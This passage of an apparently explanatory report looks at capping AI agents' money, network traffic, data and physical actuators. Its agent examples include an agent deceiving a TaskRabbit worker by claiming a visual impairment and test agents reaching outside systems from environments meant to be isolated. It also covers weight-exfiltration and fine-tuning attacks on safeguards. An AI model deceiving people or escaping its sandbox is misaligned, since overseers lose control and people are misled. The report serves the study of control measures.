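To keep a $1,000 cap equally strict, an operator would have to lower it after a year to about $600 on Zhu's estimate, or to $77 on Epoch AI's. The $77 figure is more relevant if the agent can choose its own model, because it can then switch to the cheapest one that will do the job. Most human customers don't switch so readily. But Epoch AI's rate may be too high for practical work, since developers sometimes train models specifically for well-known tests.

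It is less clear that completed tasks are getting cheaper, because newer models may use more tokens on each one. Zhu's three series for the price per task differ in direction, and each is compatible with either a rise or a fall. Zhu had only one measurement of token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu also withdrew a price-per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version.

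In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, but the cost of a full-credit answer to a given question rose because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. This difference helps explain how studies can reach different conclusions about cost. A cheap model can now give an adequate answer, but always using the best model may cost more than before.

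*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports a much faster fall in the price of completed work, with the cost of each robot subtask halving every 23 days. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 50,000-fold in a year, but the trend is unlikely to last. The calculation divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, so the early figures would be very high if the first models mostly failed.

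Ord raises a related doubt about the growing length of tasks that agents can complete, because the usual graphs leave out what the work costs. Redwood Research includes cost by estimating the longest task that a model has a more than 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of what a human would cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. This measure comes closer to showing what an agent under a spending cap could do.

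The choice of model can affect how much work a budget buys more than a year of falling prices does. At list prices in October 2026, a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese model, according to *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026). A budget of $500 would pay for 59 tasks with Astra or about 9,100 with GLM, though not necessarily of the same quality. An operator who wants to limit the amount of work as well as spending must also restrict which models can be used.

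A spending cap restricts training more at the frontier, where costs are rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the leading language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

### Privacy and financial surveillance

Money converts into other resources more easily than anything else an agent can hold. An authority with a complete record of payments could see which chips, electricity and labour a developer was buying. An undetected fund could pay for any of these, whereas an undetected shipment of chips supplies only chips. This convertibility is a good reason to meter money, but governments could also use it to justify watching almost everything people buy.

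Payments can reveal a person's illnesses, religion, politics and relationships. Under US law, a bank that reports a customer as suspicious may not tell the customer, who then has little chance to correct a mistake. A cap on agents could make these problems worse. Agents spend through accounts that belong to people and companies, so an authority that wanted to find every agent's spending would have to examine everyone's. Pearson doubts that governments could enforce laws that treat agents and humans differently when each can act for the other.

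The poor recovery figures are not a strong reason to collect more data. VinciWorks argues that Britain already has plenty of rules and powers but uses them ineffectively, and FATF's guidance emphasises faster investigation and confiscation. More reports would not help much if the money still moved before anyone could freeze it.

Operators can avoid most of this problem because they need to monitor only the accounts they gave the agent. An outside authority could limit the intrusion by having cloud companies identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. That would miss small purchases and most other uses of money, but it would not involve monitoring household spending.

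### Rating money as a resource to cap

| Property | For an operator | For an outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantifiability** | High, though the work a dollar buys keeps changing | High for deposits and stablecoins; medium for currencies with unstable prices |
| **Detectability** | High for accounts it opened; low for money the agent gets elsewhere | High inside banks; low for cash; medium for most cryptocurrency |
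| **Excludability** | High for its own cards and accounts; low for others | Medium, because banks and stablecoin issuers can freeze money only once somebody has identified it |
| **Supply concentration** | High if one account funds the agent | Medium, because there are many banks but few large stablecoin issuers |

These ratings assume that agents still need accounts in someone else's name. Pearson notes that President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations. Registering these corporations would make the agents' accounts easier to find but would also give the agents a lawful income that no operator had to approve.

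## Network access and data

An agent needs a network connection to spend the money in its account and to reach most of the data it might want. Engineers measure both traffic and data in bytes, where one byte stores a single character of plain English text. The count is exact and easy to keep, because the equipment that forwards traffic can record it automatically, but it is little help in predicting what effect the bytes will have.

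### What a byte cap limits

An office or data centre usually connects to the internet through a few gateways. Whoever controls them can close the connection, slow it down, or stop it after a certain number of bytes.

Suppose an operator allows 10 gigabytes (GB) a day to leave the environment where an agent works, and worries that the agent or a hacker will copy a model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 GB:

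1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 100 days

To copy the model, a thief would have to use the whole allowance of 10 gigabytes every day for more than three months, which gives the operator time to notice. But a message that orders a purchase is only about a kilobyte, so the same allowance permits 10 million orders a day. If the operator cut the cap to 10 megabytes a day, copying the model would take 274 years, but the agent could still place 10,000 orders a day.

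| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| An order for a purchase | 1 kilobyte | Under a hundredth of a second |
| A million pages of plain text | 3 GB | 7 hours |
| A model with 7 billion parameters | 7 GB | 17 hours |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 100 days |

A byte cap therefore limits bulk transfers but not instructions, whose effects depend on the people and machines that receive them. It protects large models better than small ones, but a thief can shrink a large model. Storing each parameter in half a byte loses some quality but cuts the transfer time from 100 days to 50.

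The cap also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If a model answers a million users a day and sends each of them 10 kilobytes of text, the company needs the full 10 GB for its customers. A thief who hid by adding only 5 per cent to that traffic would need about five and a half years to copy the large model. At a company with a hundred times as many users, 5 per cent would be 50 GB a day, enough to copy the model in 20 days.

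### Outbound limits at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a cap of this kind. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. It called these controls preliminary and experimental. Over time, it expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would struggle to copy the weights before somebody noticed. The controls can also block unusual traffic.

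Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, so an outsider can't work out how many days a theft would take. The company reported that setting the limits also helped it by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and by what route. It may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

Someone can also carry weights out of the building on a disk, which a network meter would not record. Anthropic's list of possible attacks includes stolen devices and coerced employees. An employee who needs access to the weights must therefore log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

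The outbound limit also doesn't control what Claude tells its users. Dangerous advice about biological weapons might fit in a few kilobytes, so Anthropic uses separate AI classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content.

### Checking that a connection is closed

An operator could avoid these calculations by giving the agent no outside connection, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems from environments the companies had meant to isolate.

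Isolating a network, unlike unplugging a chip, usually depends on software settings, which someone can set wrongly or later change for an unrelated reason. Network access is excludable only while those settings are correct, so the operator has to keep checking them.

Even rare mistakes become likely at scale. Suppose a laboratory runs 500 separate test environments, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a faulty setting. The chance that at least one is faulty is

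1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 per cent

Before each run, the operator can try to connect from inside the environment to addresses that should be unreachable, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. As with electricity, a second meter can also reveal use that the first one missed. If the gateway records 8 GB leaving in a day but the internet provider records 11 GB on the same line, 3 GB left by a route the gateway did not control. Neither meter would record traffic over a forgotten mobile connection.

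Checking that a network cable has been removed is easier than checking that a software rule works. But few useful agents can work without any outside service, so most operators will have to rely on rules that let some traffic through.

### Permissions by destination

Those rules can limit where an agent connects as well as how much it sends. The operator lists the addresses the agent may contact, and the gateway blocks all others.

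| | Listed destinations only | Any destination |
|---|---|---|
| **Low volume** | Short messages to known services | Short messages to anyone |
| **High volume** | Bulk transfers to known services | Bulk transfers to anyone |

An agent that books business travel under a cap of 10 megabytes a day, but with no list of permitted destinations, could still write to a bank, a journalist or another agent. A list limited to three airlines and a hotel chain would prevent that, however much data the agent sent. But if the list also included a cloud storage service, the agent could upload an entire model there unless a volume cap stopped it. An operator worried about both the instructions an agent might send and the theft of a model needs both kinds of limit.

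The number of services an agent is allowed to access is a poor measure of its reach. Access to ten airlines may be safer than access to a single email provider, because the agent can use that provider to reach anyone with an email address. The operator can also narrow a permission, for example by allowing an agent to read a website but not post to it. To enforce this, the gateway has to distinguish requests to read from requests to post, which it can't do when the traffic is encrypted unless the operator arranges to decrypt it. Otherwise, the website has to enforce the rule itself.

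### What copying does to a count

An agent keeps the data it receives over an incoming connection even after the connection is closed. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Once someone has downloaded a paper, they can share it at almost no cost, even if the original website deletes it. Societies use copyright, contracts and criminal law to discourage copying, but these work poorly across borders and may mainly restrict people who obey the law.

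Copying also makes the accounting identity useless for detecting theft. If an archive holds 1,000 confidential files and an employee secretly copies 300, the year-end count is still 1,000 and the unaccounted quantity is zero. A perfect balance is therefore no evidence that the files haven't been copied, although it is good evidence that nobody has taken chips or plutonium from a declared stock. The archive can only look for signs of the copying itself, such as access-log entries or a burst of outgoing traffic.

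In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) explain that sharing data widely can bring large gains because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once. If ten carmakers each had records of a million miles of driving and pooled them, each could train its driving system on ten million miles, and none would lose any data. Firms may still hoard their data for fear that competitors will displace them. Jones and Tonetti argue that giving consumers property rights over their data would come close to the best outcome, since consumers would weigh their privacy against the income from selling to many firms.

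A cap on data has one disadvantage compared with a cap on chips. If a regulator stops one company from using 1,000 chips, another company can use them, but stopping a company from using a dataset frees nothing for anyone else. The harm that a cap on data prevents must therefore be enough to justify it.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. A secret sales forecast, for instance, can be copied freely but loses much of its commercial value once competitors have it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that although copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, curating, documenting and hosting it use up scarce labour and equipment.

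### The attempt to restrict cryptography

An algorithm can be even harder to withhold than a dataset because it may be only a few lines long. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government failed to restrict in the 1970s. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised it in 1977 so that people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Its central step is

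encrypted message = m^e mod n

where m is the message written as a number, e and n are numbers that the recipient publishes, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. With e = 3 and n = 33, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4^3 is 64 and 64 leaves a remainder of 31. In practice n has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to reverse the step without knowing its factors.

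The dispute went beyond RSA. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that papers on cryptography at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. His letter is therefore weak evidence of a government campaign.

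Better evidence comes from Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), which draws on a declassified NSA history. According to that history, the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a law to restrict cryptographic research. The proposed bill was "dead on arrival", partly because the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, then lifted both within months after public protests.

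In August 1977 *Scientific American* described the RSA encryption method, and its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped, self-addressed envelope. They received 7,000 requests. *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023) notes that the copies did not go out until December. Until then, a government that wanted to keep the details secret had to stop only a few people, but after the mailing it would have had to recover thousands of reports and every photocopy.

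The NSA had missed an even earlier chance to intervene when it reviewed and approved Rivest's application for the research grant that he later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the application was worded too generally for reviewers to spot the threat. Unlike an official inspecting a shipment of chips, they would have had to recognise an algorithm that nobody had invented yet.

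The NSA then tried persuasion. From the early 1980s, researchers could voluntarily submit papers to it before publication. By 1982 they had submitted about 46. The NSA raised concerns about two and settled both cases with the authors. The system broke down after about a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein points out that cryptography was unusually easy to supervise, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and a government agency that understood the work. AI has many more researchers and papers, though it may also have a government agency that understands the work.

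The NSA had more success controlling things that only a few organizations handled, such as technical standards. It wanted IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely, from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight left an attacker with 256 times fewer to try. The failure to contain the new methods also did less damage than officials had feared. People had free access to the algorithms, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that for years there was little demand for encryption outside governments.

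### Why bytes and tokens don't measure value

The formula for RSA takes up about 20 bytes, while a holiday photograph may take up several million. Under a byte cap on data, the photograph would count as the larger holding. Format also affects the count. A page of typed text is about 3 kilobytes, but a scan of the same page may be a megabyte. Ten copies of a file take up ten times as many bytes as one copy but contain no more information.

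Counting tokens, as AI developers do, removes some of these problems but not the main one, because datasets with the same token count can produce models with different knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of the same size on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token count the same. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about that subject and performed about as well on others.

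The value of data also depends on what its holder already has. Judd (2026), in a proposal for managing the US government's biological data, warns that records that each pose little risk may, when combined, reveal who took part in a study or help someone reconstruct the characteristics of a pathogen. Because the risks of data don't add up the way kilowatt-hours or dollars do, an inspector who rated two datasets as harmless and added the ratings could underestimate the risk of holding both.

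### Tiered access to biological data

Some data can still be withheld, especially if it is new, specialised and held by only a few laboratories. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would review the restrictions regularly. Axios reports in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which would treat the restricted data much as hospitals treat sensitive health records.

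The framework has five levels, and each adds controls to those of the level below. A dataset's level depends on how much it could help an AI system acquire dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. Experts have to judge this from the dataset's content rather than measure it in bytes.

There is some evidence that withholding such data works. ESM3, a protein model, did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its training data left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, showed a similar weakness when its developers withheld sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. But the proposed controls focus on new data, because nobody can withdraw sequences that laboratories have already published.

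A host can keep more control over a dataset by storing it on its own machines and letting approved researchers query it, rather than giving them copies. This makes the dataset a club good. But each answer copies a small part of the data, so a user who receives a kilobyte of new data per answer could rebuild a 600-megabyte dataset in 600,000 queries. The host therefore has to limit the number of queries as well as check who is asking.

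NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same approach to trained models instead of datasets. It proposes matching access to a tool's risk and verifying that its users are legitimate, and notes that managed access also makes it possible to oversee how they use the tool. Anthropic already does something similar for its general models by exempting vetted organisations from some of its classifiers.

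Restrictions on data access may do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the framework but asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Data about a new virus is useful for designing vaccines but could also be dangerous, and a review lasting a few weeks might delay the vaccine. An approval process would need a fast route for outbreaks, and impostors would try to use it.

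### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can also withhold data from the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues studied whether this could protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Most safety training adjusts a finished model, and an attacker can often undo it with a few hundred steps of further training. A model that never learned a subject should be harder to corrupt.

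Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on relevant biology. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that seem dangerous. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training a model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set.

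The researchers tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They had to repair the test first, because always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version where a model could not compare the answers. They showed no measurable loss of general ability.

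The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier defences had failed after at most a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous topics.

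This attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour, so a cap on compute would not prevent it. The text is harder to get. The collection it came from cost its creators more than $200,000, although that sum also paid for other datasets and for tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data may become the attacker's main obstacle, but they don't know how much effort it would take to assemble a truly dangerous dataset.

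Once assembled, the dataset is easy to move. The 305 million tokens came from two passes over the same text, so the text itself is about 150 million tokens long. At about four bytes per token, it takes up roughly 600 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick and would use 6 per cent of a 10 GB daily cap.

Filtering also fails if the model can look things up. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A filtered agent with web access can therefore use knowledge its developer removed from training, if it is online. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs the model itself, because the company could connect a filtered model to a restricted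 database only for users it trusts.

It is also unclear how far the result extends, because the models were small and weak by current standards, and a multiple-choice test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as abusive language, perhaps because these don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

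An outside authority would find it hard to verify that a developer had filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies had mentioned doing so, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. The number of tokens doesn't show whether the data was filtered. The authority would have to inspect the training data or test the model, and tests can give stronger evidence that a model has certain knowledge than that it lacks it.

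### Rating network access and data

Sastry and colleagues' published ratings, which put data below compute on every property, do not separate operators from outside authorities. The judgments below do.

| Property | Network: operator | Network: outside authority | Data: operator | Data: outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantifiability** | High for bytes; low for effects | High for bytes on a line; low for one agent's share | High for bytes and tokens; low for value | Low, because holders can hide copies and value has no unit |
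| **Detectability** | High at its own gateway; low elsewhere | Medium for bulk transfers; low for short messages | Medium, because logs record access but not later copies | Low |
| **Excludability** | High while the configuration is correct | Medium, because a provider can cut a line but the user may have another | High before first access; low afterwards | Low once published; medium for new data in few hands |
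| **Supply concentration** | High if all traffic uses one gateway | Medium, because most places have several providers | High for one restricted database; low for the open web | Low, except for some specialised data |

Very large data collections may deserve better ratings than these. Copying out a 100-terabyte video archive at 10 GB a day would take 27 years, so a byte cap protects it much as it protects model weights. But a thief who knows which hour of video matters could take that hour in a day.

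## Actuators

An instruction sent over a network changes nothing in the physical world until a machine or a person carries it out. An actuator is a device, such as the motor in a robot's joint, that turns a signal into a physical change. Here the term also covers whole machines that an agent might direct, including industrial and humanoid robots, vehicles, drones, automated laboratory equipment, and remotely controlled valves and switches.

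Actuators are rival goods, and an inspector can count them as easily as chips. A count of chips can be converted into operations per second, but a welding robot, a delivery drone and a valve on a water main have no such common unit.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What a cap would limit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of machines** | The size of a fleet | A robot vacuum cleaner and a welding robot both count as one |
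| **Payload** | The weight a machine can carry | A few grams of some substances can kill |
| **Force** | How hard a machine can push or grip | A light touch can open a valve |
| **Speed** | How fast a machine can move or strike | A slow crane can drop a heavy load |
| **Reach or range** | How far away a machine can act | What it does when it gets there |

Most of these quantities also don't add up in a useful way. Ten robots that can each lift 5 kilograms may be unable to move a 50-kilogram crate, and one robot that can lift the crate can't do ten jobs at once. The type of load matters as well as its size. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for installing factory robots, contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

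A physical unit works better if the cap is aimed at one particular harm. Engineers have set such caps for robots that work beside people without a fence.

### Force limits for robots beside people

In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that limits how hard such a robot may press or strike each part of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, gives the full list, which includes these limits:

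| Body region | Force when trapped (N) | Pressure when trapped (N/cm²) | Force in a brief impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face** | 65 | 110 | None given |
| **Abdomen** | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| **Chest** | 140 | 120–170 | 280 |
| **Hands and fingers** | 140 | 190–300 | 280 |
| **Thighs and knees** | 220 | 220–250 | 440 |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple, so 140 newtons on a trapped hand is like a 14-kilogram weight resting on it. The limits double for a brief impact on most of the body, but not on the head or face, and designers are supposed to prevent any contact with the head.

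A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit, and pressure depends on the area of contact:

pressure = force ÷ area

A gripper that presses on the back of a hand with 140 newtons exerts 280 N/cm² through an edge of 0.5 square centimetres, which is well over the limit, but 70 N/cm² through a pad of 2 square centimetres. The same arm can therefore pass with one gripper and fail with another.

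To check a robot, a tester fixes a gauge where a person's body part would be and lets the robot hit or squeeze it. A spring in the gauge imitates the stiffness of that body part. DGUV wants employers to inspect these robots every year and measure again after anyone changes the program. If an agent kept rewriting the robot's movements, the last measurement would soon be out of date.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University Medical Center in Mainz. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), researchers pressed a device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers, who pushed a button when they reached their pain threshold. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure.

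The force limits have a weaker basis. Reviewers of 180 publications chose values meant to keep any injury below the mildest grade on a standard scale, but according to a later research report for DGUV, no one had verified them in experiments with people. In tests on 112 volunteers, the pain limit for a blunt object pressed against the abdomen was 60 newtons, while the specification allows 110. A robot that complies can therefore cause pain, though it should not seriously injure anyone.

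Whoever programs the robot has to turn these limits into a speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the standard rule for brief impacts, which is that the energy of the collision must not exceed what the body region can absorb at its limit. If the body behaves like a spring, this gives

maximum speed = F ÷ √(k × m)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m is the product of the robot's mass and the body part's mass divided by their sum. Suppose the moving arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, and take the hand as 0.6 kilograms and the chest as 40. With DGUV's stiffness values, the arm may strike a hand at 1.4 metres per second but a chest at only 0.6, although both have a force limit of 280 newtons. The effective mass also changes with the arm's position and the direction of the blow, so no single speed limit corresponds to a given force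 limit.

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that this made the method of limiting force a formal requirement. The limits are in an annex that ISO labels "informative", so they are guidance. The standard does not cover military and police robots, consumer products or places open to the public.

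The companion standard, ISO 10218-1, defines a class of robots whose hardware limits their speed and force. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, the moving parts of a Class I robot weigh no more than 10 kilograms, and it can't move faster than 250 millimetres per second or exert more than 50 newtons of force. Testers must judge it by the most its hardware can do, ignoring any limits that its safety functions impose.

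Fifty newtons is below the force limit for every part of the body. It produces 100 N/cm² over the smallest contact area in the test, 0.5 square centimetres, which is also below every pressure limit. Even if all 10 kilograms moved at full speed, the robot would carry about 0.3 joules, as much as an apple dropped from 30 centimetres. An agent that took over the controls could not make the arm stronger. This makes the cap one of the more reliable ones on any resource, as long as nobody fits a sharp tool.

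But all these limits concern harm to someone the robot hits or squeezes. They don't prevent harm it could do by handling objects, since fifty newtons is more than enough to press a key, open a tap or move a test tube.

### How many robots there are

Factories had about 5.08 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025 and installed 603,000 during the year, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reported in DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the growth in the stock at 9 per cent, which implies about 4.66 million a year earlier. In millions, the accounting identity gives

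4.66 + 0.60 − retirements = 5.08

so about 180,000 robots left service. Nobody counted them, though. IFR has traditionally assumed that a robot works for 12 years and then retires, so its total is a book inventory with no physical count to check it against. If a factory keeps a 15-year-old robot running, the total doesn't include it.

Figures for other robots are less complete. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as delivery and cleaning machines, and 34.2 million consumer robots. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. Adding them to the count of factory robots would give a total made up mostly of household machines.

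Humanoid robots are still rare. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, and IFR says many current uses need a person to operate the robot remotely. DCNews reports that buyers bought many of them to generate training data for AI models, and that carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten. It cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million deliveries by 2030, so a cap based on today's numbers would soon need revising.

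### Registering drones

Factory robots stay where their owners install them, but drones move around, so governments have tried to make drones identifiable. The United States requires owners to register any drone over 250 grams, and any lighter drone they fly for business. Since September 2023, registered drones have also had to broadcast Remote ID, a signal that gives an identifying number and the positions of the drone and its operator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held off enforcing the rule until March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters were scarce.

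The register doesn't provide a reliable count of drones, since hobbyists can use one registration number for all of theirs. Remote ID has a similar weakness to a declared inventory, because a receiver picks up only the drones that broadcast. To measure compliance, an airport would need a second sensor, such as radar. If radar tracked 200 drones in a month and the receiver detected 140 of them, the compliance rate would be 70 per cent. Even a drone that complies may go unchecked. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID.

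A drone's manufacturer has more power to stop it from flying than someone who can only identify it. DJI, the largest manufacturer, used to program its drones not to take off in restricted areas such as airports. In January 2025 it replaced these locks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI could still exclude drones from these areas in principle, but it chose to stop doing so.

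### Screening orders for DNA

Some machines depend on supplies that only specialised companies sell, and those companies can control who gets them. For example, laboratories often order synthetic DNA instead of making it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, check who each customer is and compare the order with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. They can ask questions or refuse the order. The group has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

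Screening orders for synthetic DNA limits what a laboratory can make without anyone having to count its equipment. Companies decide whether to fill an order based on its contents and the customer, so screening resembles the tiered system for biological data more than a quota. Like banks and cloud providers, each company sees only its own customers. Screening has also been voluntary in most countries. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but a May 2025 executive order called for its revision.

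Laboratories can also buy machines that synthesise DNA on site. The machine's maker is then the natural place to control access, and has to build screening into the product or check who buys it.

### Is there a bottleneck like the one for chips?

No company dominates robots the way Nvidia dominates AI chips, but the market is becoming more concentrated by country. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of those. An authority outside China that wanted to cap robots could not control most new ones.

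Access to actuators is easier to restrict through their components. The compact motors in many robot joints use permanent magnets made with rare-earth elements, and China makes about 90 per cent of these magnets. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. By May, its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and some carmakers had paused production.

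Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. By this one company's account, the supplier asked how a component would be used before releasing it, as an authority capping robots would want to do. Exports recovered over the summer. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after talks with the United States.

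IFR's figures show no sign that the restrictions held back robot installations overall. Worldwide installations rose 11 per cent in 2025. Outside China they stayed at roughly 250,000, as growth in the United States, India, Brazil and elsewhere made up for declines in countries such as Japan and Germany. The figures can't show whether more magnets would have led to more installations, because demand in some countries was weak anyway.

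Magnets would be a poor way to meter humanoid robots. If each humanoid contained 4 kilograms of magnets, the 7,000 sold in 2025 would have needed 28 tonnes, while China exported about 58,000 tonnes in 2024. A robot maker could hide its purchases among those for cars, fans and headphones. Leading AI chips are much easier to single out because they have few other uses. Engineers can also build motors without rare earths, though such motors tend to be heavier or less powerful.

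Precision gears come closer to being a component that only robots need. They convert a motor's fast rotation into slow, accurate movement at the joint. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, have long led this market, and Nabtesco claims about 60 per cent of sales of its type of robot-joint gear. Chinese companies now make competing gears. Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into straight-line motion. These are hard to mass-produce, but both European and Chinese companies make them. A cap on gears or screws could delay a new robot maker but would not stop one for long.

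### Machines that an agent can borrow

An agent can use machines its operator doesn't own, so counting the operator's machines doesn't show how many the agent can use. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and that the laboratory had tested more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making proteins. OpenAI did not have to own any of the laboratory's robots to run these experiments.

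Borrowing can also happen without permission. In February 2026 a man who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller found that he could access about 7,000 others. An inspector visiting his home would have counted only one robot. In November 2023, hackers took over a device that controlled a pump at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. An owner can take a machine back this way if somebody is on site and the machine has manual controls.

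An operator can restrict an agent's physical reach more by limiting which addresses it can contact than by limiting machines. An outside authority could require laboratories and other services that run machines for remote customers to record who gives the instructions. Those records would cover rented machines but not hacked ones.

### People who work for agents

People are the most versatile means of physical action. A person can climb stairs, open an unfamiliar lock, sign for a parcel and drive across town, and a count of machines would include none of this.

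In the best-known case, from 2023, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a worker than that it could hire one unaided.

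Agents have since taken a more direct part in hiring. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose staff. Their formal employer is still Andon Labs, a company that can be held accountable. In February 2026 the website RentAHuman began letting agents post paid tasks for people to do. A task on such a site doesn't prove that an agent decided to hire someone, because a person may have told the agent what to post.

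An operator's spending cap limits how much work an agent can pay for. At $20 an hour, including platform fees, a $500 budget buys 25 hours. An outside authority could ask hiring platforms to identify the person or company behind each agent, much as banks identify their customers. Workers can also refuse a task that looks wrong, but someone who sees only one errand may have no reason to refuse. A favour that an agent obtained by persuasion would not count against the spending cap or appear in a platform's records.

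### Rating actuators

| Property | Machines: operator | Machines: outside authority | Hired people: outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|
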